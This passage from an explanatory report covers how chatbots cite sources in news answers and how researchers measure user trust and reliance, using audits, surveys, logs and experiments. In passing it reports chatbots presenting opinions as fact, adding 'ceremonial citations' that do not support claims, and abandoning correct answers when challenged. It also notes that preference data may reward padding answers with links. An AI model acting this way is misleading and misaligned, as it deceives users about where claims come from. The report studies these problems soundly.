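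The 141 of 2,221 answers counted as editorialising include only cases where a reader might mistake the chatbot's slant for the broadcaster's. An equally opinionated answer that drew on other websites would not have counted. Gemini had the highest rate, at 11%. The journalists recorded lesser problems in another 305 answers across the four assistants.

The raters also had an interest in the result. They worked for organisations that lose readers to chatbots, and CBC/Radio-Canada is one of the Canadian media groups suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Hiding the assistants' names protected against favouritism between companies, but raters could still care how an assistant treated their own newsroom. Readers can check the raters' judgements in the published examples by comparing each answer with the source's words. Those judgements are well supported in the Vondra and SVT examples but more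 debatable in the "positive steps" one.

Answers to contested questions had problems far more often than answers to simple ones. 40% of the answers about whether Orbán was a dictator had a significant problem other than sourcing, as did 38% of those about whether climate change was getting better. Only 9% of the answers about how many countries were hosting the 2026 World Cup did. An evaluation made up of simple factual questions would therefore miss most of these problems.

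### What has changed since 2025

These rates are for products from mid-2025, when the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini's ran on 2.5 Flash. Companies have replaced their models several times since then, so the figures can't be taken as the rates for today's assistants.

There were already signs of improvement at the time. The BBC compared 362 answers from its own December 2024 test with 237 from the later study. The share of answers with significant problems of any kind fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with problems telling opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. The samples were small and the methods differed slightly. The first test used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the later study used free ones, so better subscriptions can't explain the improvement.

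When the study came out, the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it seems not to have published a repeat by July 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covers an EBU event in Geneva that month, still gives the October 2025 figures.

Newer audits measure somewhat different things. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 with 2,100 factual questions based on same-day reporting from six regional BBC services. When given multiple-choice options, the best systems answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. This is good evidence that current chatbots can find fresh facts. But a multiple-choice score doesn't measure whether a chatbot credits an opinion to the right person, because a chatbot can pick the right option without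 attributing anything to anyone.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports that GPT-5 cited the BBC in 0.2% of cases, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none and Gemini 3 Flash in 6.9%, although every question came from a BBC story. Stanford HAI attributes this largely to the BBC's efforts to keep AI companies off its site, which some companies respect. In the EBU study, broadcasters lifted their blocks for the test, so the assistants could read pages they often can't reach in ordinary use. An auditor today should expect links to lead to second-hand accounts, and may have to trace an opinion through one to the person who first expressed it. The chatbots in the Stanford HAI test also relied heavily on English-language pages for news from elsewhere, which makes checking harder for a reader who asked in Hindi or Turkish.

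Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, includes the separation of fact from opinion among its criteria for judging chatbots. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of them by hand. None of the models repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions, but they were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources, and in a few cases the answer itself changed from one day to the next. An audit of a single answer is therefore a poor guide to a product. Finding a current rate for a particular chatbot requires auditing repeated answers to the questions its users ask.

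### Citation recall and precision

Researchers who audit many answers need scores that they can compare. Two common ones are citation recall and citation precision:

- Citation recall = factual statements that their citations fully support ÷ all factual statements
- Citation precision = citations that support the statement they belong to ÷ all citations

Each score can reveal a problem that the other misses. A chatbot that made ten factual statements and cited a supporting source for only the safest one would have a precision of 100% but a recall of 10%. One that attached five links to every sentence might have high recall because one link in each group happened to be right, but its precision would be low. Neither score counts links that aren't attached to a statement. Perplexity gave NRK an answer about the Myanmar earthquake that listed 19 web addresses at the end but referred to only three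 of them in the text.

Liu and colleagues' 2023 audit of AI search engines counted a citation that supported part of a statement towards precision only if the statement's citations together supported all of it and no single citation did. The engines had an average recall of 51.5% and a precision of 74.5%. The definitions are still useful, although these figures are out of date. The audit also found that answers people rated as more useful tended to have worse citations.

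Liu's figures are not directly comparable with the EBU's 31%, because Liu and colleagues counted statements and citations, while the broadcasters rated whole answers, and a long answer has more chances to go wrong. How reliable a chatbot seems can therefore depend a good deal on which rate its company publishes. For example, if 97% of a chatbot's citations are sound, each answer has ten of them and errors are independent, about 26% of its answers will contain at least one bad citation (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

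In an invented example of the calculation, a town council turns off the streetlights from midnight to 5 a.m. A resident asks a chatbot whether the council was right, and an auditor splits the answer into 12 statements.

| Statement | Page cited | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The scheme began in March 2024 | Council notice | The same date |
| 2. It covers 3,200 lamps | Council notice | The same number |
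| 3. It saved £140,000 in a year | Council accounts; local newspaper | The same sum on both pages |
| 4. Electricity use for lighting fell by 38% | Council accounts | The same figure |
| 5. Main roads stay lit all night | Council notice | The same statement |
| 6. Recorded night-time crime did not rise | Police figures | No rise |
| 7. The town is as safe as it was before | Interview with a councillor | Her words, about a scheme she proposed |
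| 8. Night-time road accidents fell | Local newspaper | Only a total for day and night together |
| 9. Most residents support the scheme | Council survey | Most of the 212 people who filled in an online form |
| 10. Two neighbouring towns do the same | None | Nothing to check |
| 11. The savings are impressive | None | The chatbot's judgement |
| 12. The council made the right choice | None | The chatbot's judgement |

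Statements 11 and 12 are judgements, so the auditor leaves them out of the recall calculation. Of the ten remaining statements, the first seven have full support, so recall is 7/10, or 70%. Statement 9 has only some support, because its claim about "most residents" relies on 212 volunteers on a website. The ten statements also have ten citations, because statement 3 has two and statement 10 has none. Eight of the citations support the statements they accompany, so precision is 80%.

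Statement 7 passes both tests because the page opens and contains the words. But the words are the opinion of the councillor who proposed the scheme, and the answer presents them as a fact about the town. If the auditor moves the statement to the opinion column, recall falls from 70% to 67% (6 of 9) and precision doesn't change. This difference is small for a problem that could change the resident's mind, since the verdict in statement 12 depends heavily on the claim that nobody is less safe. Adding "according to the councillor who proposed the scheme" would fix the problem.

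An audit should therefore report opinions and judgements separately from citation support. In the streetlight answer, the chatbot did not credit its one borrowed opinion to the person who held it, and it marked neither of its two judgements as its own. An auditor who left out those counts could truthfully describe the answer as 80% precise and miss what was most misleading about it.

### Whether the chatbot used the page it cites

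Recall and precision measure whether a page supports a claim. They would be the same whether the chatbot took the claim from the page or wrote it from its training and found the page afterwards. Abbas and colleagues, Wallat's team, and Khan and Bhuyan all had to alter the retrieved passages to test for this difference. Such tests require control over what the model receives, which developers have but users and outside auditors usually don't.

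An auditor outside the system can sometimes find clues that a claim didn't come from the cited source. In a May 2025 answer to Radio France, Gemini treated Trump's return to office as something that might happen, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. An assistant that answered from old training data and attached a citation would make this kind of mistake, but one that misread the page might make it too. Another clue is detail that the cited sources don't contain. ChatGPT gave SRF, the Swiss German-language broadcaster, many precise figures for China's exports that appeared in neither of the two sources it cited. The journalist could hardly tell whether the figures were true or invented.

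The Finnish broadcaster Yle told the EBU that many answers contained "ceremonial citations", references that create an impression of thorough research but don't support the claim. Readers can catch these by reading the cited page. But if the system wrote a sentence first and then chose a page because it agreed, the citation may pass every check.

Whether the system found a page before or after writing a claim hardly matters for a simple fact. If the page gives Claude Shannon's date of birth, the reader can confirm it either way. The order matters more for a contested claim, where the reader may take the citation as a sign of what the evidence shows. A system that writes "safe for most adults" and then looks for support could cite the magnesium seller's page without finding the health service's warning. An auditor can partly compensate by searching the original question again and looking for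 pages that disagree. If developers recorded when the system fetched each page and when the model wrote each sentence, an auditor could at least identify citations to pages fetched too late to have influenced the text.

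## Measuring what users take an answer to be

An auditor can establish that the verdict on the streetlights was the chatbot's own and that the claim about safety came from the councillor behind the scheme. But the audit can't show whether the resident who asked read the whole answer as a summary of official records or as the opinion of a well-informed machine. To find that out, researchers interview people who are using a chatbot, survey the public, read logs of real conversations and run experiments. These methods produce different findings about users, and some of the differences come from the methods themselves.

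### Interviews

Anyone who uses a system has at least a rough idea of how it works, which researchers call a mental model. The most direct way to study mental models is to ask users about them in person. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 students at King's College London who knew other chatbots but were new to Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser. Each student thought aloud while looking up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and planning a weekend visit to a city. The interviewer then asked why Copilot had included particular information and linked to particular websites.

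Most of the students pictured a search engine that summarises. One said that Copilot had "made its own search" and turned the results into a short list. That description is close to what happens, since Copilot retrieves results from Bing and writes from them, but it leaves out the model's judgement and what the model learned in training. When the interviewer asked how Copilot chose its material, the students usually said popularity, but they meant different things by it: the top five results, the most visited pages, the statement that most websites repeat, or the answers that earlier users had liked. These are all ways of counting, and none involves deciding that a health service deserves more weight than a shop.

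The students also tended to expect the same question to get the same answer later if the sources hadn't changed. Full Fact's ten weeks of daily questions suggest this expectation is too optimistic.

One participant thought Copilot had taken a side on a current event and refused to admit it. The participant decided that the system was not allowed to state its opinion and so "sneaks in an article" that reflects it. This reading is partly right, because the choice of articles can tilt an answer. But the evidence doesn't show that Copilot had an opinion and deliberately chose an article to convey it, since the tilt could equally have come from whatever Bing returned. A single remark shows that some people read answers this way, but not how many. The group was also mostly young and included only three men.

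Interviews can influence the beliefs they are meant to measure. Before each answer, Copilot displayed a line such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho", and Seymour and colleagues acknowledge that this may have shaped what the students believed. The interviewers had also introduced Copilot by asking it for the day's weather in London, to show that it had access to current information. Students who then described it as a search engine may have been repeating what the interviewers had just shown them.

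The wording of a question can also affect how participants answer. "Why were these linked websites chosen?" implies that something made a choice. The interview script in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) includes the question "How do you think ChatGPT generates responses?", which leaves more of the explanation to the participant.

An interviewer can also change how carefully people read. One student asked for the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and judged a link reliable because its address ended in .org.uk and it seemed to belong to the National Health Service. When the interviewer asked what the website was about, it turned out to offer training in how to talk to people in distress, under a name that included "thyme". The student still thought the listed drawbacks were correct, because they sounded logical, but began to have doubts. Without the question, the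 student might never have noticed that the site was about something else. Another participant said there was no point in opening a citation when the answer already gave the information needed. Interviews are therefore useful for learning why people do or don't check citations, but they are a poor way to measure how often people check.

Mental models are worth measuring because they affect what people do when something goes wrong. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro in which users with a computing background or a lot of practice saw a nonsensical answer as an error and carried on. Novices saw it as something the chatbot had done of its own accord, and found it uncanny. Simpler mental models can also accompany greater trust. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Park and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21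 people and found that they had simpler ideas about services built around ChatGPT than about those built around Google's Gemini, and trusted the ChatGPT services more.

### Surveys

Twenty students are too few to show how common a belief is. *Americans Have Mixed Views of AI and an Appetite for Regulation* reports a much larger poll by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank. The poll asked what happens when someone asks a tool like ChatGPT a question. 45% of respondents thought that the tool looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses. About two-thirds therefore chose an explanation in which the answer already exists before anyone asks, which leaves no room for the chatbot's own judgement.

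Poll respondents may answer a question they had never thought about before. Someone who pictures a chatbot as a search engine, as the students did, might have chosen the database option as the closest match, and would have been partly right, because chatbots now look things up. Nass's experiments also showed that people don't always act on the beliefs they report.

The institute also used web panels, whose members choose to join. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, selects its panel at random (Reed, 2026, *Methodology*), so its percentages are a more reliable guide to the whole country.

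In Pew's latest figures, from August 2026, 59% of American adults say they see AI summaries in search results often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Eddy notes that the summaries may have become more common, that people may have become better at noticing them, or both. Seeing a summary is also different from reading one. In February, 60% said they ever read them, and another 10% weren't sure (Pew Research Center, 2026, *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*).

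Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 15% of Americans get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never do. Among those who ever get news this way, 57% say they at least sometimes come across information they think is inaccurate. This figure measures only suspected errors, and readers who have never noticed one may have received accurate answers or missed the mistakes. When Pew asked chatbot news users how easily they could tell what was true, 29% said it was easy, 36% said it was difficult, and 34% were not sure.

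Trust figures are even harder to interpret, because surveys that appear to measure the same thing can produce very different numbers. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, published two such surveys in 2026. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) covers dozens of countries. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarises the institute's later nine-country survey, which Simon co-authored.

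| Survey | Respondents | What they were rating | Share expressing trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2026 | Americans who had seen AI summaries | Information in the summaries | 58% (at least some trust) |
| Reuters Institute, June 2026 | Everyone | News from chatbots | 20% |
| Same survey | Chatbot users | News from chatbots | 44% |
| Same survey | Non-users | News from chatbots | 17% |
| Simon, November 2026 | People who used AI for news | The answers | 72% |
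| Same survey | People who used AI for factual questions | The answers | 75% |

A newspaper could truthfully report that either a fifth or three-quarters of people trust chatbots. The 20% figure mostly reflects people who don't use them. The gap between 44% and 72% is harder to explain, because both figures seem to describe people who use chatbots for news. The June average works out at 20% only if "users" are about a tenth of the sample, which matches the 10% who get news from chatbots each week. The countries differ, and the questions may too. Someone can trust the answers to their own questions and still distrust "news from chatbots" as a category.

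A high trust figure doesn't explain why people use chatbots. In the nine-country survey, 64% said a main reason was getting a faster and easier answer, and only 21% said AI gave them more reliable information than other sources. People may rely on a chatbot simply because it saves time, even if they consider it no better than the alternatives.

Surveys are least dependable for measuring what people do. Across 27 countries, 4% of all respondents told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9% used chatbots for news, so that is close to half of those users. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) describes Pew's analysis of Google searches, which found that people hardly ever clicked on the sources in an AI summary. Both findings could be correct, because they cover different products and one counts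 people while the other counts visits. But the Reuters Institute warns that its respondents may have misremembered or wanted to appear careful.

### Conversation logs

Chat logs preserve what people typed, so they don't rely on users' memory. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges, each consisting of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Some came from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity conversations that users had shared publicly, and others from ChatGPT users who had agreed to let researchers collect their chats. In 368,644 of the exchanges, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation.

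Of these qualifying answers, 31.9% invoked an outside authority with words such as "research" or "experts", while 1.33% contained a web address. Readers who think a blended answer reports search results may therefore be responding to wording that only suggests a search.

Both figures are rough. Software searched the answers for certain phrases, and in a small manual check only 67% of its detections were right. If that rate held for the whole set, the 31.9% would fall to about 21%. The 1.33% may be too low, because the saved records didn't keep everything that appeared on the screen. Perplexity is known for listing its sources, yet only 0.5% of its saved answers contained a written web address. Of its answers that appeared to cite something, 40% had no surviving link or source record. The gap between claimed and visible support would still be large at 21%, but the records can't show how many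 links users saw.

Biswas and Lin also used a language model to label what each user did next:

- *Checking* is asking for evidence, reasons or confirmation, as in "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?"
- *Challenging* is disputing the answer or offering a correction.
- *Accepting* is carrying on without visibly doing either.

Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the qualifying answers and were counted as accepting the rest. The remaining 71% or so doesn't measure how often people believe chatbots, because "accepting" covers too many kinds of behaviour. The man with the magnesium question might read the answer, open the health service's page in another tab, decide against the tablets and then ask the chatbot about herbal tea. He would be logged as accepting the answer, and so would somebody who found it useless and changed the subject.

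"Checking" has a different weakness, because the user is asking the system that produced the claim to confirm it. "Are you sure?" shows doubt, but the reply may add no evidence, and some models abandon correct answers when challenged. A user who challenges an answer may be an expert correcting a mistake or someone wrongly disputing a correct one. Since nobody marked the chatbots' answers as right or wrong, the labels can't show whether users questioned the incorrect ones.

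The logs also leave out answers that the user never replied to. That excludes most final answers, including those that satisfied people, those that drove them away, and those they acted on. A single reviewer checked 200 examples of each label and found that the model was right about 89% of the "checking" cases and 92% of the "challenging" ones. The reviewer didn't look for cases that the model had missed.

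Logs are good at showing where doubt occurs. Biswas and Lin looked at conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges and picked out the tenth in which users questioned the most, checking or challenging at least 70% of the answers. These made up 14% of conversations that began with a request for technical help and 12.4% of those that began with a search for information, but only 5.2% of those about writing. One likely reason is that users can tell an answer was wrong when its code fails to run, whereas a bad summary of the evidence on magnesium looks the same to them as a good one.

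Logs are much weaker evidence of what causes users' reactions. Users were more likely to question an answer that contained a web address than one without. Links might prompt people to read more critically, or chatbots might add links more often to answers on disputed subjects, where people would have argued anyway. Researchers would need an experiment to separate these explanations.

### Experiments on the belief that machines are objective

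If people think a chatbot is objective, they may read its judgements as findings. Communication researchers use the term "machine heuristic" for the belief that a machine will report the facts without bias because it follows rules, has no feelings and has nothing to gain. Researchers in Germany tested this belief in two experiments with a fictitious chatbot called ChatAI.

In the first study, in October 2023, 508 people imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. They then read a finished conversation in which ChatAI explained the subject accurately. Half of them saw a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. Everyone used seven-point scales to rate ChatAI's objectivity and trustworthiness and the credibility of the information.

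The notice had no measurable effect on trustworthiness or credibility. It lowered perceived objectivity slightly, but by less than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. More than half of the participants failed a question about what they had been told about the chatbot's sources, but excluding them hardly changed the results. Participants' existing attitudes to chatbots were far more closely related to their ratings than the notice was.

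In the second experiment, in February 2024, 1,059 new participants read the same information, attributed either to ChatAI or to a human scientist, "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt". Participants rated the scientist as more objective, although the researchers had expected the chatbot to benefit from its reputation for objectivity. Participants also rated the scientist as more trustworthy (5.64 against 5.11) and the scientist's information as more credible (5.38 against 4.96).

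This counts against the idea that people automatically consider a machine more objective than a person. It doesn't show that they consider chatbots biased, since ChatAI's scores were well above the middle of the scale. The comparison was with a professor, and a chatbot might score higher against a politician or a dietitian employed by a company that sells magnesium.

Presentation also affected how objective people found the text. Some participants saw it appear gradually, with signs that somebody was typing, while others saw the same information all at once under headings. People found the gradual version more objective, whether they attributed it to the chatbot or to the scientist.

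The researchers also conclude that perceived objectivity explains much of why participants trusted the scientist more. The two ratings were strongly correlated, but participants gave both in the same sitting after reading the same text, so a generally good impression could have raised both. To show that objectivity produces trust, an experiment would have to change only perceived objectivity. The notice about data sources was an attempt to do this, but it barely changed the objectivity rating.

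No participant in either experiment talked to the chatbot or had a mistake to catch. The experiments can therefore show how people rated a source, but not whether they would have relied on it when it was wrong.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that trust affects reliance but doesn't determine it, because people also rely on a system to save time or effort. Raees and Papangelis (2026) likewise warn in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that trust scores don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. They went through 729 search results and found only 22 studies that met their criteria, which included an objective measure of appropriate reliance, and 20 of those studied novices.

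Under-reliance gets less attention, although it can do as much harm, for example when someone ignores a correct warning about kidney disease. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) makes the same general point, but also cites an experiment on shopping research in which people using an AI search tool tended to accept the first answer they got, even on hard tasks where the tool was often wrong.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three signs that people are relying on a system too much:

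- They accept its answers more often than the answers are right.
- They accept wrong answers more often than right ones.
- They accept wrong answers when they would have been right alone more often than they accept right answers when they would have been wrong alone.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment with the fictitious chatbot Theta, people agreed with Theta far more often than it was right. This agreement may overstate how much they relied on Theta, because each question had only two options and some people would have chosen the same answer without seeing Theta's.

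Researchers can deal with that problem by asking for a decision before and after the advice. The advice helped if someone switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and did harm if they switched the other way. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance can't be inferred when the person and the system agreed from the start. Someone who had already decided to buy magnesium, and buys it after a chatbot recommends it, may not have relied on the chatbot. But people who have just committed to an answer may defend it, whereas most chatbot users ask before they have formed a view.

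### Why a trust score can mislead

Suppose a company tests a new way of displaying answers. Users see 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and accept or reject each one. A decision is correct when the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. The new display raises acceptance of right answers from 70% to 85%, and of wrong answers from 50% to 65%.

| Result per 100 answers | Old display | New display |
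|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 42 | 51 |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 18 | 9 |
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 20 | 26 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 20 | 14 |
| **Correct decisions** | **62** | **65** |

The display has made users more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. They are no better at telling the two apart, at least by the simplest measure, the gap between the two acceptance rates, which was 20 percentage points before (70 − 50) and is still 20 (85 − 65). A survey would probably find that trust had risen, since users now accept 77 answers instead of 62, and the company could truthfully say that people make more correct decisions.

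That helps here only because most of the answers are right. If 40 were right and 60 wrong, the same acceptance rates would reduce correct decisions from 58 to 55. A display that increases correct decisions in a test with easy questions could therefore reduce them on difficult ones.

Whether the new display is an improvement also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Among the original 100 answers, it leads users to accept nine more right answers and six more wrong ones. The extra errors outweigh the gain if accepting a wrong answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is almost certainly true for drug doses, but probably not for restaurant tips.

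The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. Psychologists often use d′ ("d-prime"), which converts the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers to positions on a bell curve, then subtracts the second from the first. On this scale, a rise from 70% to 85% is larger than a rise from 50% to 65%, so d′ increases in this example, from 0.52 to 0.65. But the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 68% to 66%. A team should choose its measure before it sees the results, and report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately so that readers can calculate the other measures.

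*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people more willing to accept both correct and incorrect recommendations. Low satisfaction ratings can also mislead, because designs that make people stop and think may reduce over-reliance but get worse ratings. Reliance can also change while reported trust stays the same. A trust score is still useful to a company that wants to know whether people are willing to use its product, but it doesn't measure whether they use it well.

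### Measuring how people read an opinion

All these calculations require someone to decide which answers are right. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that there is often no agreed standard when people ask a chatbot about ethics or what to do with their lives. Researchers can't score "The council made the right choice" as correct or incorrect, so they can't count a resident who agrees with it as over-relying in the usual sense.

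A researcher can still measure whether the resident knows whose opinion it is. People would read the streetlight answer and say whether each statement came from the council, the police, a councillor or the chatbot, or whether they couldn't tell. The researcher would then check their responses against the auditor's table. For the verdict in statement 12, the correct response is the chatbot. Statement 7, "The town is as safe as it was before", is a councillor's opinion, and a reader who confidently attributes it to the police has mistaken it for a crime statistic. Readers who haven't opened the link can't know that a councillor said it, so their best response is "can't tell".

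The test could also distinguish two problems that need different remedies. If readers get statement 7 wrong before they open the link but right afterwards, the answer obscured something that the page makes clear. If they still get it wrong with the page in front of them, a more visible link won't be enough.

Like an interview, this kind of test makes people read more carefully than they normally would, so it shows how well they can tell where claims came from when they try. Researchers could get closer to everyday reading by having people use the answer to decide how they would vote on the streetlights, then asking them without warning where each claim came from. Some of the mistakes would then be failures of memory, but those matter too, because a resident who forgets that the verdict was the chatbot's may repeat it to the neighbours as a fact.

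## Showing sources so that users can check them

In the streetlight answer, a small number after "The town is as safe as it was before" could link to the interview with the councillor. Residents who open the interview can learn that the reassurance comes from the person who proposed the scheme, but those who only notice the number may assume that the claim has solid evidence behind it. Designers decide whether users see such links, how many they see, how much text each link covers and what it looks like. These choices affect what users can learn about where a claim came from and how much work it takes to check it.

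### Whether to cite

Without citations, users can't tell retrieved evidence from what the model learned in training, and they have to search for each claim themselves. Citations give them a place to start checking, but also make them trust the answer more before they have checked anything. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2024 experiment that measured this effect with 303 people. Each participant asked ten of their own questions and rated their trust in GPT-4's answers from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five. Some of those who saw citations were given irrelevant web addresses, which the software took at random from other people's questions.

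In a study by Ding and colleagues, trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones about 0.13. The evidence for the study's conclusion that even random citations increase trust is weak, because the difference is tiny and the analysis treated 3,040 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten.

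The software produced the relevant citations by searching Google for the finished answer and attaching the top results. These pages may have supported the answer, but they weren't sources in the strict sense, because the answer was written before the search.

Ding and colleagues also recorded how often people checked a citation, which meant moving the mouse over its number to see the web address. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when people read the page. Participants checked 10% of the answers that had citations. When they checked an answer with random citations, they rated it 7.55 on average, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Seeing an irrelevant address may have cancelled the benefit of having a citation, or people may have checked the answers they already doubted. Participants' trust in the chatbot's next few answers did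 not measurably change.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) gives firmer evidence from a larger experiment, in which 4,927 American adults saw text from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, including gun control and vaccine schedules. Reference links made people trust the text more and more willing to share it, with no measurable difference between valid links and links that led nowhere. The increase in trust was larger among people without a college degree and was statistically significant on only three topics: jobs lost to AI, civilian oversight of the police and policies against inflation.

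Invented links are now less of a problem. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* found that they made up only 1–2% of citations in 2026. A real link to a page that doesn't support the claim is harder to notice, because the page opens normally.

The main difficulty is that people often take a citation as proof and don't open it. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) describe the Pew study, in which users clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits. The study counted only the first three sources under each overview, so the true figure could be a little higher. In a small study by Ouyang and Narechania (2026), *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even while judging accuracy, they clicked on about 12% of ChatGPT's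 references and a smaller share for most of the other chatbots. They mostly rated their satisfaction with the answers above 4 out of 5.

Readers can reasonably trust a link they haven't opened if they recognise the website or have learned that answers with links are usually better. But this habit misleads them when the link is bad, and Li and Aral's participants trusted broken links as much as working ones.

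### Whether opening the sources helps

Defenders of citations can reply that sources still help users who open them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by Kim and colleagues, has data that can test this. The researchers gave 308 Americans eight factual questions each, along with answers from a fictitious chatbot that was right half the time. They chose questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each answer came with or without an explanation (a paragraph of supporting detail), and with or without three links to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages.

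| What people saw | Gave the right answer when Theta was right | Gave the right answer when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Theta's answer alone | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Links alone improved people's decisions both when Theta was right and when it was wrong. Explanations alone made people more likely to accept Theta's answer in either case. When people had both links and explanations, they lost most of the protection against wrong answers that links alone gave.

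Explanations can still be worth adding to links if the chatbot is right often enough. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved in the same way, they would have given the right answer 74% of the time with explanations and links, and 69% with links alone. People would do equally well with either design if the chatbot were right about 57% of the time. At 90%, links alone would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did nearly seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which might be true of a drug dose.

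People opened at least one link in about a quarter of the cases where they had any, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, the results were as follows:

- People who had no links gave the right answer 19.5% of the time.
- People who had links but didn't open them were right 24.2% of the time.
- People who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time.

The reply therefore has some support, but 63% of those who opened a link still gave the wrong answer. They may not have read the page closely, or they may have picked a page that lacked the relevant fact. People also chose whether to open a link, so some of the difference may come from the kind of person who checks.

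Links were also associated with better decisions among people who didn't open them. Links raised accuracy on Theta's wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, and cases in which someone opened a link account for only a little over half of that gain. Kim and colleagues suggest that sources encourage slower thinking, and people did take longer when they had links. But links also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave no explanation, links raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although about two-thirds of those answers were still incorrect.

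Some people caught errors without any source. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered yes, then put the country's population at 213 million out of 430 million for the continent. People gave the right answer 30.3% of the time when an explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it was consistent. The contradictions occurred naturally in only three questions, so the errors in those questions may have been easier to spot for other reasons. Chen and colleagues' later experiment, with contradictions in half of the answers, also suggests that contradictions help people catch errors. Designers could have software look for contradictions and highlight them, which would take the user less effort than opening a page.

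### How many sources

Ding and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between answers with one citation and answers with five. But 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations looked at a source's address at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one. More citations may prompt more checking, or they may just make it more likely that the mouse passes over one by accident.

Companies already show users many sources. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) found an average of about 7 citations per answer for ChatGPT, 12 for Google's AI Overviews and 16 for Perplexity. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found an average of 9 across four AI search engines, counting only answers that had citations.

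Developers may have a commercial reason to make chatbots give long lists of sources. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed people's choices between answers from two AI systems and found that they tended to prefer the one with more citations. Irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29), and citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Training a model on such choices would risk teaching it to pad its answers with links.

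Extra citations swayed users less on *SciArena* (2025), where people compare answers about scientific literature, and users there preferred citations that matched the answer's claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging research answers preferred fewer citations, as long as they were more varied, and marked answers down when the citation numbers in the text didn't match the reference list. People with research questions probably have more reason to look at the references. For news, *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that the number of citations stopped mattering once both answers cited a news outlet, and that users showed no clear preference for higher-quality outlets.

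Every extra link makes an answer take longer to check. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened a link spent about a minute longer on the question. At that rate, opening all 16 links in a typical Perplexity answer would take about a quarter of an hour, and few people will spend that long on one question.

Users also can't tell from the number of links whether the pages are independent or agree with one another. The streetlight answer has three sources (the council notice, the accounts and the councillor's interview), but all come from the council's side. The magnesium answer also had three links, but to pages that disagreed. One good source is usually enough for a simple fact. For a disputed claim, linking to one strong page on each side, and labelling which side each supports, would help users more than adding a fourth page that agrees with the first three.

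### How much text a citation covers

A list of sources for a whole answer takes less work to produce than any other kind of citation, but it is the hardest to check because it doesn't show which claim each page supports. Some lists also include pages that the answer doesn't cite. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compared a chatbot's ordinary chat window with the version for developers and found that only the chat window had a "More Results" panel of additional sources. Users can't tell from such a panel whether a page influenced the answer or only appeared in the same search.

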